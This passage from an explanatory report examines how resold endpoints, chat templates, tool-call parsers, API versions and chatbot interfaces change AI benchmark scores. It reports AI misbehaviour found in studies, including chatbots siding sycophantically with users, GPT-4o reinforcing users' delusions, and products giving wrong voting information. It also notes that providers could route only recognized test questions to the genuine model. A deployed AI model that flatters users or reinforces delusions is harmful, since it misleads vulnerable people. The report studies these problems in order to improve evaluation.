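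The true number of substitutions may be lower. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false-alarm rate for LLMmap, but they used only three honest endpoints. If the rate were the 31% that Fang and colleagues found with a larger set of models, LLMmap would wrongly flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints. LLMmap also names the closest match in its library, which may not be the model actually running. It matched two supposed GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, but they probably weren't running such a small open-weight model, because they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025.

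There is stronger evidence that the resold endpoints behaved differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though all three passed the identity check. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning, but truncated replies could also explain the gap. An evaluator who used one of these resellers and checked only the model's identity would have published a score less than half the official one.

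Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways with a classifier that uses features such as the correctness, length and format of answers. The classifier attributed 97% of the official endpoint's replies to GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it attributed between 13% and 97% of replies to that model. A change in reasoning settings would also alter these features, so the low figures do not directly measure how many requests went to another model.

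Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 resold endpoints on eleven platforms, ten of which claimed to serve Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of these platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. Mismatch rates reached 47.9%, but two Opus endpoints failed narrowly, at 8.2% and 9.0%.

A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF detected 95% of such cases only once the share of requests sent to a budget model reached 15% to 34%, depending on the pair of models. A reseller who diverted one request in twenty could easily escape notice and would change a benchmark score only slightly.

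These studies provide little evidence about mainstream hosts. Zhang and colleagues excluded Azure and OpenRouter because both document where requests go, and Lin and colleagues did not name the gateways they tested.

### Changes over time

An endpoint may change after it passes a check. Fang and colleagues repeatedly tested 16 endpoints starting on March 15, 2026, and found no significant change for seven weeks. At nine weeks, the disagreement rate of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and a second model narrowly failed the test. On September 10, they retested 11 endpoints once each. Ten still matched their first results, but the disagreement rate of Z.ai's GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. The test cannot show whether the weights or the serving software had changed.

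Using a pinned snapshot guards against one cause of drift, which is the developer putting a new model behind the same name. A name ending in "latest" is meant to point to the newest version, so if an evaluator runs half a benchmark before an update and half after, the score averages the results of two models. A "preview" name usually refers to an unfinished model that the developer may revise or withdraw.

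Even when an evaluator pins a model snapshot, the software that serves it can change. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, that kept the company's software from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

Some APIs return a code called `system_fingerprint`, which usually changes when the underlying model does. In repeated 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues saw one code from the official endpoint and four from one gateway. A constant code is weak evidence of stability, because whoever runs the endpoint controls that field. A better check is to save a sample of outputs at the start of an evaluation and compare it with a new sample at the end. Model Equality Testing can make this comparison, and it works for closed models too because the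 reference sample comes from the endpoint itself.

### What outsiders cannot verify about closed models

For a closed model, the developer's endpoint is the only reference available to most outsiders. They can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's, or the developer's endpoint with its own earlier outputs, but they cannot show that it runs the same weights, at the same precision, as the model described in the developer's safety report. If the developer compressed the model before anyone took a first sample, later comparisons would not detect the compression.

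A provider that recognizes test questions could also send only those questions to the correct model. KBF makes this harder by generating new questions that look like ordinary requests, but Fang and colleagues do not claim that it protects against a provider that recognizes them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat a passed test as a lack of evidence for substitution, not as proof that the model is genuine.

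Cryptography could in principle prove which computation produced an answer without revealing the weights, but it is far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a small Llama model, or roughly a month for a 1,000-token answer. A developer could instead run Token-DiFR on its own traffic, and an evaluator working inside the company could check the results. Outsiders would still have to trust that the check used the weights the developer had named.

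## How do API versions and tool-call formats change a score?

An endpoint can run the exact weights it advertises and still make a model appear bad at using tools if there is a fault in the chat template, which formats the conversation, or in the parser, which processes the reply. Such a fault rarely affects a multiple-choice test, but it can greatly lower an agent's score.

### A tool call is a piece of text

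As Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026), tool calls are text in a pattern the model learned in training. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, and the harness offers one tool, `get_weather`, with the fields `city` and `day`. The chat template writes the tool's description, the user's question and a marker that opens the model's turn. The model writes a marker that starts a tool call, then the tool's name, the arguments `{"city": "Lisbon", "day": "tomorrow"}` and a closing marker. The parser finds the markers and passes the name and arguments to the harness as a structured request. The harness fetches the forecast and adds "rain, 14 °C" to the conversation. The template turns the longer conversation into text again, and the model tells the user to expect rain.

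If the template leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message in ordinary prose, adding that Lisbon is often wet at this time of year. The parser finds no call, the harness treats the added text as the final answer, and the scorer marks it wrong. Even with the right template, the model might label its call `get_weather:0` when the parser accepts only `functions.get_weather:0`. The parser then discards the call, even though the tool, city and day were correct.

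Researchers run into such faults when they host models themselves. *IntentKV* (2026), a study of how to save memory when running agents, describes two. The inference engine SGLang gave each tool call a long identifier, but Mistral's software accepted only identifiers of nine letters and digits, so the second turn of every multi-turn task crashed. The researchers fixed that fault but not the other, in which SGLang's parser, built for a later GLM release, garbled GLM-4-9B-Chat's tool calls.

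*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well models extract values from component datasheets. In that test, 23% of the runs with Qwen3.6-27B failed because of how vLLM's chat template handled reasoning. The model planned its final "submit" call in its private reasoning, then ended its turn without writing the call. When the researchers reran the experiment with reasoning switched off, only one error remained, with a different cause. This fix is awkward for evaluators because a model may do worse at the task itself without reasoning.

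### Kimi K2 and its verifier

The best-documented case is Kimi K2, the open-weight model from Moonshot AI that also appeared in Epoch AI's provider test. Moonshot AI designed it for agents and soon heard from users that its tool calls worked much better at some providers than at others. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures the difference by sending 4,000 requests to a provider and comparing the replies with those from Moonshot AI's own API. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools, and the model must either call a tool or answer in words. In one public sample, shown in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a user makes cryptic remarks about a wallpaper listing while a search tool is available. The official API answered in words, so a provider whose copy of the model searched the web would differ from it.

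The verifier's main measure, trigger similarity, shows whether a provider's copy calls tools on the same requests as the official API. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that the official API also made. Recall is the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made. Trigger similarity combines them in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%, for example, F1 is about 84%. A perfect score is unrealistic because the model's choices are partly random. Repeated runs of the official API averaged 84% for the K2-0905 version and 76% for K2 Thinking, a later reasoning version. Moonshot AI therefore accepts anything above 80% for K2-0905 and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

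The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of a provider's tool calls whose arguments fit the tool's declared fields. The table gives results from 15 November 2025 for the hosts that Moonshot AI tested with both versions. Moonshot AI tested the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang alongside the commercial providers.

| Host | K2-0905: calls made | K2-0905: schema accuracy | K2 Thinking: calls made | K2 Thinking: schema accuracy |
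|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 1,703 | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 1,305 | 99.8% | 2,119 | 99.0% |
| Novita | 1,299 | 100% | 1,778 | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 2,071 | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | 3,657 | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | 2,128 | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% | 1,874 | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,277 | 72.4% | 1,878 | 95.7% |
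| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 1,893 | 84.6% |

A provider's result with one version did not reliably predict its result with the other. DeepInfra had no invalid calls with K2-0905 but about one in eight with K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud improved from 72% to 96%.

Neither measure is enough alone. Groq, which Moonshot AI tested only with K2-0905, made 1,042 calls, all valid, but its F1 was 69.5% because it often called tools on different requests from the official API. Nebius made 644 calls and had an F1 of 50.6%, which implies that it made only about 485 of the official API's 1,274 calls. Chutes's copy of K2 Thinking called tools too often, on more than 90% of requests. It made nearly all the official calls but also about 1,750 others, so its F1 was 68.1%.

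The verifier treats Moonshot AI's own API as correct by definition, and Moonshot AI sells access to that API in competition with the providers it grades. The verifier also checks single replies without running any tools, so a schema accuracy of 76% does not show how many tasks an agent would fail.

### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running the verifier on K2-0905 with vLLM. At first the model made 218 valid calls, against 1,286 from the official API. The engineer found three causes.

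The most damaging fault was the one in the Lisbon example, where the marker that opens the model's turn was missing. Kimi's template adds this marker only if the engine passes it a particular setting. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that its code names explicitly, but Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without an error. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text. The engineer found the fault by applying the template separately and sending the resulting text to a lower-level endpoint, which fixed most of the failures.

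Another fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. When the text accompanying the call was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list into the prompt as programming code. Moonshot AI corrected the template.

The last fault was in the parser, which required identifiers such as `functions.search:2`. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead, usually when that style had appeared earlier in the conversation, and the parser then failed and discarded the whole call. Moonshot AI's own API avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model.

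After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, though the same account gives 971 elsewhere. The engineer did not count the gain from each fix, but fixing the missing marker clearly produced most of it. Correcting the two prompt faults also made the odd identifiers rarer.

Schema accuracy fell from 88% before the repair (218 of 248 calls were valid) to 76% after it (1,007 of 1,325). An evaluator who checked only this measure would have preferred the broken setup, even though it missed at least four-fifths of the calls the official API made. Many of the 318 invalid calls after the repair were to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot AI's API prevents such calls through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the declared format. vLLM lacked this safeguard for Kimi, and its absence may also explain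 why several other hosts scored 72% or 73% with K2-0905.

Moonshot AI later released a broader test with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings. The official API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode and checks that the user's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back. The new Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts:

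- a check that the provider enforces the required settings, which it must pass before the rest of the test
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, which exposes faults in how the provider prepares images
- AIME 2025, whose long answers bring out memory bugs and damage from quantization that short tests miss
- the earlier tool-call test
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software

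A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Kimi has not released the SWE-bench part, the only one that tests a complete coding agent, because it depends on a separate computing environment.

### Reasoning lost between turns

A reasoning model works through a problem privately before each tool call. On later calls, it can read its earlier commands and their results, but it can read the reasoning behind them only if that reasoning has been added back to the conversation. This depends on the API version and the harness.

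OpenAI offers two main interfaces. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, write that the older one, Chat Completions, drops a model's reasoning between calls, while the newer Responses API keeps it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke attributes the difference to OpenAI hiding its models' reasoning, which leaves a user of Chat Completions with no reasoning to send back. The Responses API can store the reasoning on OpenAI's servers or return it in encrypted form. Developers such as DeepSeek return the reasoning as readable text, which a harness can include in the next request.

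The two most quoted figures for this effect have changed slightly as people repeated them. Epoch AI cites a gain of "up to 3%" from the Responses API on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* gives 3% on "SWE-bench", without "up to" or "Verified", from internal tests with the same prompt and setup. It does not specify whether this means three percentage points or 3% of the score, which would be about two points for a model at 70%. Coffey and Mital report a 5% gain for GPT-5 on tau-bench and attribute it entirely to preserved reasoning.

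Epoch AI also cites a 23-point gain on tau-bench from using MiniMax's own API instead of standard Chat Completions. In the original test, MiniMax (2025) instead compared its open-weight model M2 with the model's earlier reasoning kept and with that reasoning removed.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
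| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

An evaluator could therefore lose the 23 points even on MiniMax's own endpoint by using a harness that discards the reasoning, while another host could avoid the loss by passing the reasoning back properly. MiniMax reports no error bars, but the 2.2-point difference on SWE-bench is about one standard error for 500 repairs, so it could be due to chance. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. A coding agent can recover much of its earlier thinking by rereading the files it changed, which may be why its score depends less on saved reasoning.

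By late 2026, OpenAI's strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, could call tools only through the Responses API, according to OpenAI's *deployment checklist*. Epoch AI was still using Chat Completions for OpenAI models in May 2026. Using Chat Completions makes no difference on single-turn tests such as GPQA-Diamond, where there is no earlier reasoning to lose, but it could lower a score on a multi-turn test such as SWE-bench Verified.

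If a harness edits earlier messages, for example by shortening an old tool result to save space, even the Responses API may drop the saved reasoning that follows the edit. OpenAI warns that the model may then repeat work or give worse answers. The API's reply records the loss in a field called `input_transformations`, which an evaluator can log. From GPT-5.3-Codex onward, a harness must also send back a label that distinguishes the model's progress notes from its final answers, or the agent may stop early.

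A gateway or a compatibility layer can hide these differences. Many companies accept requests in the Chat Completions format so that customers can switch easily, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's version supports only some of its models' features. Epoch AI recommends using each developer's own software library.

### Native and prompted tool calls

An evaluator can describe tools through the API's tool-call feature (native function calling), or describe them in the prompt and extract the calls from the model's text. Prompting lets an evaluator use the same format for every model, and models have also scored higher with it in some tests. In *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, a user noted that a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 85.65 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with prompted calls and 79.65 with native ones. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025),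 models chose the right tools 87.5% of the time when they could name them in plain language, compared with 69.1% with structured calls.

More recent evidence favors the format that a model was trained on. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a message format called harmony, which most hosting software converts to and from Chat Completions. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes a harness that uses harmony directly and offers the tools the model seemed to have been trained to use. Mavrin identified those tools by giving the model no tool definitions and recording which tools it tried to call. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI published 60.7%) and 91.7% on AIME 2025 with tools (OpenAI published 90.4%).

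The larger gpt-oss-120b has a published SWE-bench Verified score of 62.4% but scores only 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. In the leaderboard logs, Mavrin found 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that the leaderboard's harness did not provide. Mavrin attributes the whole 36-point gap to the mismatch between model and harness. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments used the smaller model and changed the tools and the message format together.

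Training on one format can make a model worse at another. Ronacher found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, when they used the edit tool of Pi, an open-source coding agent. Older Claude models did not do this. In the invalid calls he inspected, the edit itself was correct, but Pi rejected the extra fields. Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, silently removes unknown fields, so the same output would have succeeded there. Ronacher suspects that training in a harness that tolerates extra fields taught the models that they are harmless. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edit calls failed. None failed with Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to use constrained decoding. Removing earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failures, so keeping that reasoning can help an agent plan but also make more of its calls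 invalid.

A tool-calling score may also rise only because the model's answers better match the expected format. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, separate formatting gains from gains in skill by converting answers to a common form before scoring them, and by testing prompts that teach only the format. They attribute several apparent gains in skill on the Berkeley leaderboard to better formatting. An evaluator can rescore saved replies in the same way without running the model again.

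### How the model edits a file

Coding agents use several formats to tell the harness which lines of a file to change. In OpenAI's patch format, the model writes a block of removed and added lines under strict layout rules. With string replacement, it quotes the old text exactly and then gives the new text. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) added a third format, hashline, in which the harness labels every line with a short code and the model refers to lines by their codes.

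Bölük tested 16 models on 180 small bugs that he had inserted into files from React, a JavaScript library, with three runs per bug, and changed only the edit tool. The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% to 68.3% when it stopped using patches, and about half of Grok 4's patches failed to apply. Chance cannot explain a 62-point gap on 180 tasks. But the edit tool is unusually important in these tasks, because the bugs are easy and the description names the function to repair.

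Bölük's case for his own hashline format is weaker. With Gemini 3 Flash, hashline scored 5 points higher than the best alternative. In *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin compared hashline with string replacement on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, using three models. Together, the models solved 143 of 180 tasks with replacement and 136 with hashline, a difference that chance could easily produce. nwyin did not test the patch format, so this result does not contradict Bölük's main finding.

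Other work supports the finding that some formats handicap models. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), models were far less accurate with formats that rely on line numbers than when they rewrote the code in full, even when the researchers numbered the lines for them. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that larger models handle string replacement better than smaller ones, so testing every model with the same format can exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. Most of the agents surveyed in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) use string replacement, and a few use different formats for different models.

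Changing how tools are organized often has more effect on the number of steps and tokens an agent uses than on its success rate. *The Devil Is in the Interface* compared six sets of tools with similar abilities over 11,700 attempts at software repairs. Models that acted by writing Python performed about as well as those using plain shell commands, but took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens. Under a tight token budget, that saving could determine whether an agent finishes.

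### How small failure rates add up

As in the earlier bug-fixing example, an agent that needs 50 valid calls in a row finishes about 60% of the time if each call has a 99% chance of being valid, but only 8% of the time if that chance is 95%. A four-point difference between two endpoints, barely visible in a test of single calls, could produce a 52-point difference in an agent's score.

Retries reduce these losses in practice. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), agents doing simulated office work with a fixed set of tools made a median of 14 calls per task, and 93.3% of calls succeeded. If any failed call had ended the task, only 38% of agents would have reached the end of 14 calls, so agents must have continued after a failure in most tasks of that length. One retry per failed call raises the 8% in the earlier example to 88%.

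Models do not always retry a failed call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested open models after temporary faults, such as a dropped connection, where repeating the same call is the right response. Five of the six models in one comparison did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. If an agent retried 37% of its failed calls and gave up after the rest, the 8% would rise only to about 19%. How the harness presents the error also matters. When Woo and colleagues restated the error in a new message with a sentence of advice, success after visible errors on the ToolMaze benchmark rose by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but there was no measurable gain on a second benchmark.

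Retrying cannot help when a parser rejects the same label every time, or when a missing marker produces no error message for the model to act on. Successful retries also use up tokens. In Bölük's test, Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer tokens once its edits stopped failing. An agent with a fixed token budget can therefore recover from every rejected call and still run out of tokens before it finishes the task.

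## Do chatbot products perform like the models behind their APIs?

Most people use a model through a product such as the ChatGPT website. Outsiders usually cannot see the product's system prompt (its hidden instructions), its sampling and reasoning settings, or which model answers. Evaluators run most of their tests through the API, but readers often assume the results describe the chatbot.

In the largest comparison so far, chatbots scored slightly lower than their APIs on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The gap can be much larger for behavior such as flattery or encouraging delusions, where the chatbot has done worse than the API for some models and better for others.

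### Seven chatbots and their APIs

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven chatbots with the closest matching API models on the same questions. The chatbots were GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, and the Fast and Thinking modes of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from nine benchmarks, six of them well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning, which the researchers cut from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three covered social bias, expert facts and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked each chatbot and API model every question five times between March and May 2026, collecting about 102,000 answers.

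Wang and colleagues tried to rule out other causes of a difference between chatbot and API results. They used one subscription tier per company, sent everything from the same network, started each trial in a new browser profile, and switched off memory and personalization. They also disabled web search and other tools, except Gemini's search, which could not be switched off, so they told the model not to use it. Because a company can update a model at any time, their software held each question until every browser and API session was ready, then submitted it to the chatbots and APIs within seconds. The same program scored both sets of answers.

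They write in the main text that they asked every question in a fresh chat, but in an appendix that they ran the 200 bias questions one after another in a single session. This contradiction probably matters little, because a rerun in fresh chats barely changed the scores, from 84.0% to 83.1% for Claude Haiku and from 93.9% to 93.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

On average, models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Of the 63 combinations of chatbot and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and the API scored higher in 40 of them.

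| Benchmark | What it tests | Average API lead (points) | Largest API lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITA | sycophancy in personal disputes | 11.9 | 28.4 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| WinoGrande | working out who or what a sentence refers to | 5.3 | 19.0 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| AA-Omniscience | expert facts | 3.9 | 9.8 (Gemini 3 Flash Fast) |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 3.5 | 8.7 (GPT-5.3 Instant) |
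| BBQ | social stereotypes | 2.2 | 4.6 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 1.6 | 5.0 (GPT-5.3 Instant) |
| MMLU | academic subjects | 1.6 | 4.0 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible ending | 0.9 | 3.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| ARC | school science | 0.3 | 1.2 (GPT-5.3 Instant) |

The sycophancy test, AITA, accounts for much of the average gap between the API and the website. The mean gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. AITA uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post is paired with a reversed version in which the writer is at fault, and a model loses the point if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku sided with the writer both times in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% through the website.

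Lost answers do not explain the gap, although they did at some providers of open-weight models. Wang and colleagues could score 99.9% of the replies, and they excluded the rest from the calculation instead of marking them wrong.

They also compare the gap with the difference between two model versions, and conclude that changing the access route can hurt performance as much as downgrading the model. That comparison is misleading because the newer version, GPT-5.4 Instant, did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks. The two differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API, but that figure doesn't measure how much a user loses by going back to the older version.

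### Repeated runs and rankings

The chatbots were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the product interface. GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande again showed the largest difference, with 95.9% through the API and 77.5% through the product interface.

Something other than ordinary randomness probably affected that test. If the answers had varied independently, the gap between the two routes would typically have moved by about 3 points from run to run. The published standard error implies about 11, so the website must have scored much lower in some runs than in others. OpenAI may have used a different model or reasoning setting for some of those requests, but outsiders cannot check.

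Wang and colleagues then ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by chatbot score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. It was 0.96 on the expert facts, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores fell between about 92% and 96%.

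The low correlations are partly due to chance. When seven systems score almost the same, repeating the test through the same API would also change their order. With only seven systems, even two unrelated rankings typically have a correlation about 0.4 above or below zero. Some reversals were still large. Claude Sonnet led Claude Haiku by 5.1 points on WinoGrande through the API and trailed it by 0.7 through the website.

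### Copying a product through its API

The gap between a chatbot and its API would be a minor inconvenience if evaluators could reproduce the chatbot's behavior by adjusting the API settings. Wang and colleagues tried this by changing the three kinds of settings available to outsiders: system prompts, sampling and reasoning.

For five of the seven systems, the researchers added publicly circulating versions of the product's system prompt to the API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbot but did not close the accuracy gap. The paper reports that the average size of the gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The individual results it lists average 3.8 and 4.2 points instead, but the conclusion is the same with either pair.

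These averages hide large changes in both directions, as the AITA scores show. A higher score means less sycophancy.

| System | API | API with circulated prompt | Product interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

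Adding the circulated prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking's API scores close to its chatbot's, moved Gemini's well past its chatbot's, and moved Claude Opus's further from its chatbot's. The largest mismatch was on HellaSwag, where GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the API and 91.3% on the website, but 63.0% through the API with the circulated prompt. System prompts clearly affect these scores, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circulated texts may be incomplete or out of date, so the experiment does not show how closely an evaluator could match the chatbots with the real prompts.

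Wang and colleagues tried three temperatures and two values of top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its more likely tokens, and found no significant change in accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight comparisons, where GPT-5.4's HellaSwag scores varied by 2.2 points. But they ran these tests only on HellaSwag and the bias questions, where the gaps were already small. Nobody has checked whether a different reasoning setting would explain the 19-point gap on WinoGrande or the 28-point gap on AITA.

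Some audits deliberately use a copy of a chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), who studied whether Amazon's assistant Rufus served speakers of some dialects worse than others. They compared Rufus with a replica they built on the GPT-4o-mini API. A replica is useful for experiments because researchers can change one part at a time. But it is poor evidence about the product unless they also test the product, because a replica can behave less like the product than the plain API does, as happened with GPT-5.3 Instant.

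The comparison's main limitation is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the chatbot use the same checkpoint, or saved version of the weights. Wang and colleagues matched the two by name and by the companies' documentation. Only two of the six API names they used included a date, and even a dated name does not determine which checkpoint the website uses. If ChatGPT served a more compressed copy of GPT-5.4 than the API did, the study would count the resulting loss in performance as an effect of the interface. Users would still get the lower performance, but an evaluator could not tell which part of the product caused it.

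### Flattery, delusions and hostility

On AITA, six of the seven chatbots were more sycophantic than their APIs, and the difference for the seventh, GPT-5.3 Instant, was not statistically significant. An earlier audit of ChatGPT found a large difference in the opposite direction, so products don't always behave worse than the plain models.

Kirgis and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to someone slipping into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They took 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing automated test. One is from a person who believes that elevators are responding to their thoughts. The open-weight model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. The researchers ran every scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which made 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message by hand in the website conversations. Two research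 assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors, including delusion reinforcement and sycophancy, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the score is the total strength per turn.

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Its harmful behaviors scored 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 on the website, while its helpful behaviors scored 0.3 and 2.4. It suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website. These differences are between two and three times their standard errors. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, where its harmful behaviors scored 1.95, compared with 2.26 on the website, and its helpful behaviors scored 5.05, compared with 3.22. The difference in harmful behavior is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

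In the early turns of the conversation, GPT-4o on the website was much less likely to reinforce delusions than GPT-4o through the API, but by about turn 15 the two were similar. A single-message test would therefore have made the website look safer than it was for someone who kept talking.

OpenAI had described the two API models as versions of what ChatGPT was running, for use in evaluations. A possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI had begun moving some sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and there was no sign that the API did this. If so, some replies the assistants graded as GPT-4o may have come from another model. Kirgis and colleagues also reached the API through the gateway OpenRouter, which adds another layer between the model and the test.

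Timing had a larger effect than the access route for GPT-5. SpiralBench's developer ran the GPT-5 endpoint in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same endpoint in October, helpful behavior exceeded harmful by a similar factor. An evaluator who tests the API in one month and the product two months later could easily mistake a change in the model for an effect of the interface.

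A third study found a difference in the same direction as the AITA results, but its evidence is much weaker. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave language models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian. They compared API and chatbot answers for seven models, and the API versions looked less hostile and aggressive. This surprised them because they had expected the chatbots to have stricter safety controls.

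The two sets of answers differed in more than the access route. The chatbot answers came from the personal accounts of 15 volunteers, most of whom used the chatbot daily, in applications with memory functions. The API prompt asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the chatbot prompt asked for an accurate answer that matched the model's "state". With 15 people spread over seven models, a few unusual accounts could also shift the result.

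Fedorinina and colleagues found that the chatbots' scores correlated with their users' own scores, but this doesn't show that memory made the chatbots more like their users. They calculated each correlation across 40 scales for one person. Such a correlation will be high whenever people and models both tend to score high on the same scales, even if the chatbot has no information about its user. A better test would compare each chatbot's scores with those of its own user and the other 14 users.

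These studies suggest that models perform slightly better on knowledge and reasoning through the API than in chatbot products, at least for three companies' products in spring 2026. They do not support a general rule for behavior, since testing only the API would have overestimated how often ChatGPT's GPT-4o reinforced delusions and underestimated how often Claude Haiku flattered its users.

### The dispute over voting information

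This uncertainty became a public argument before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. About 6% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

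Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. An API request normally has no system prompt or web search unless the developer adds them, and a model without search is likely to give outdated answers about deadlines. The answers averaged about ten citations each, so search was probably active for much of the test, but that average covers all seven products and is weak evidence about Claude. However, with search off on both routes, Wang and colleagues found that Claude models scored 2.5 to 5.7 points higher on expert facts through the API than through the chatbot. They did not test election safeguards,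 which could have a much larger effect on answers about elections.

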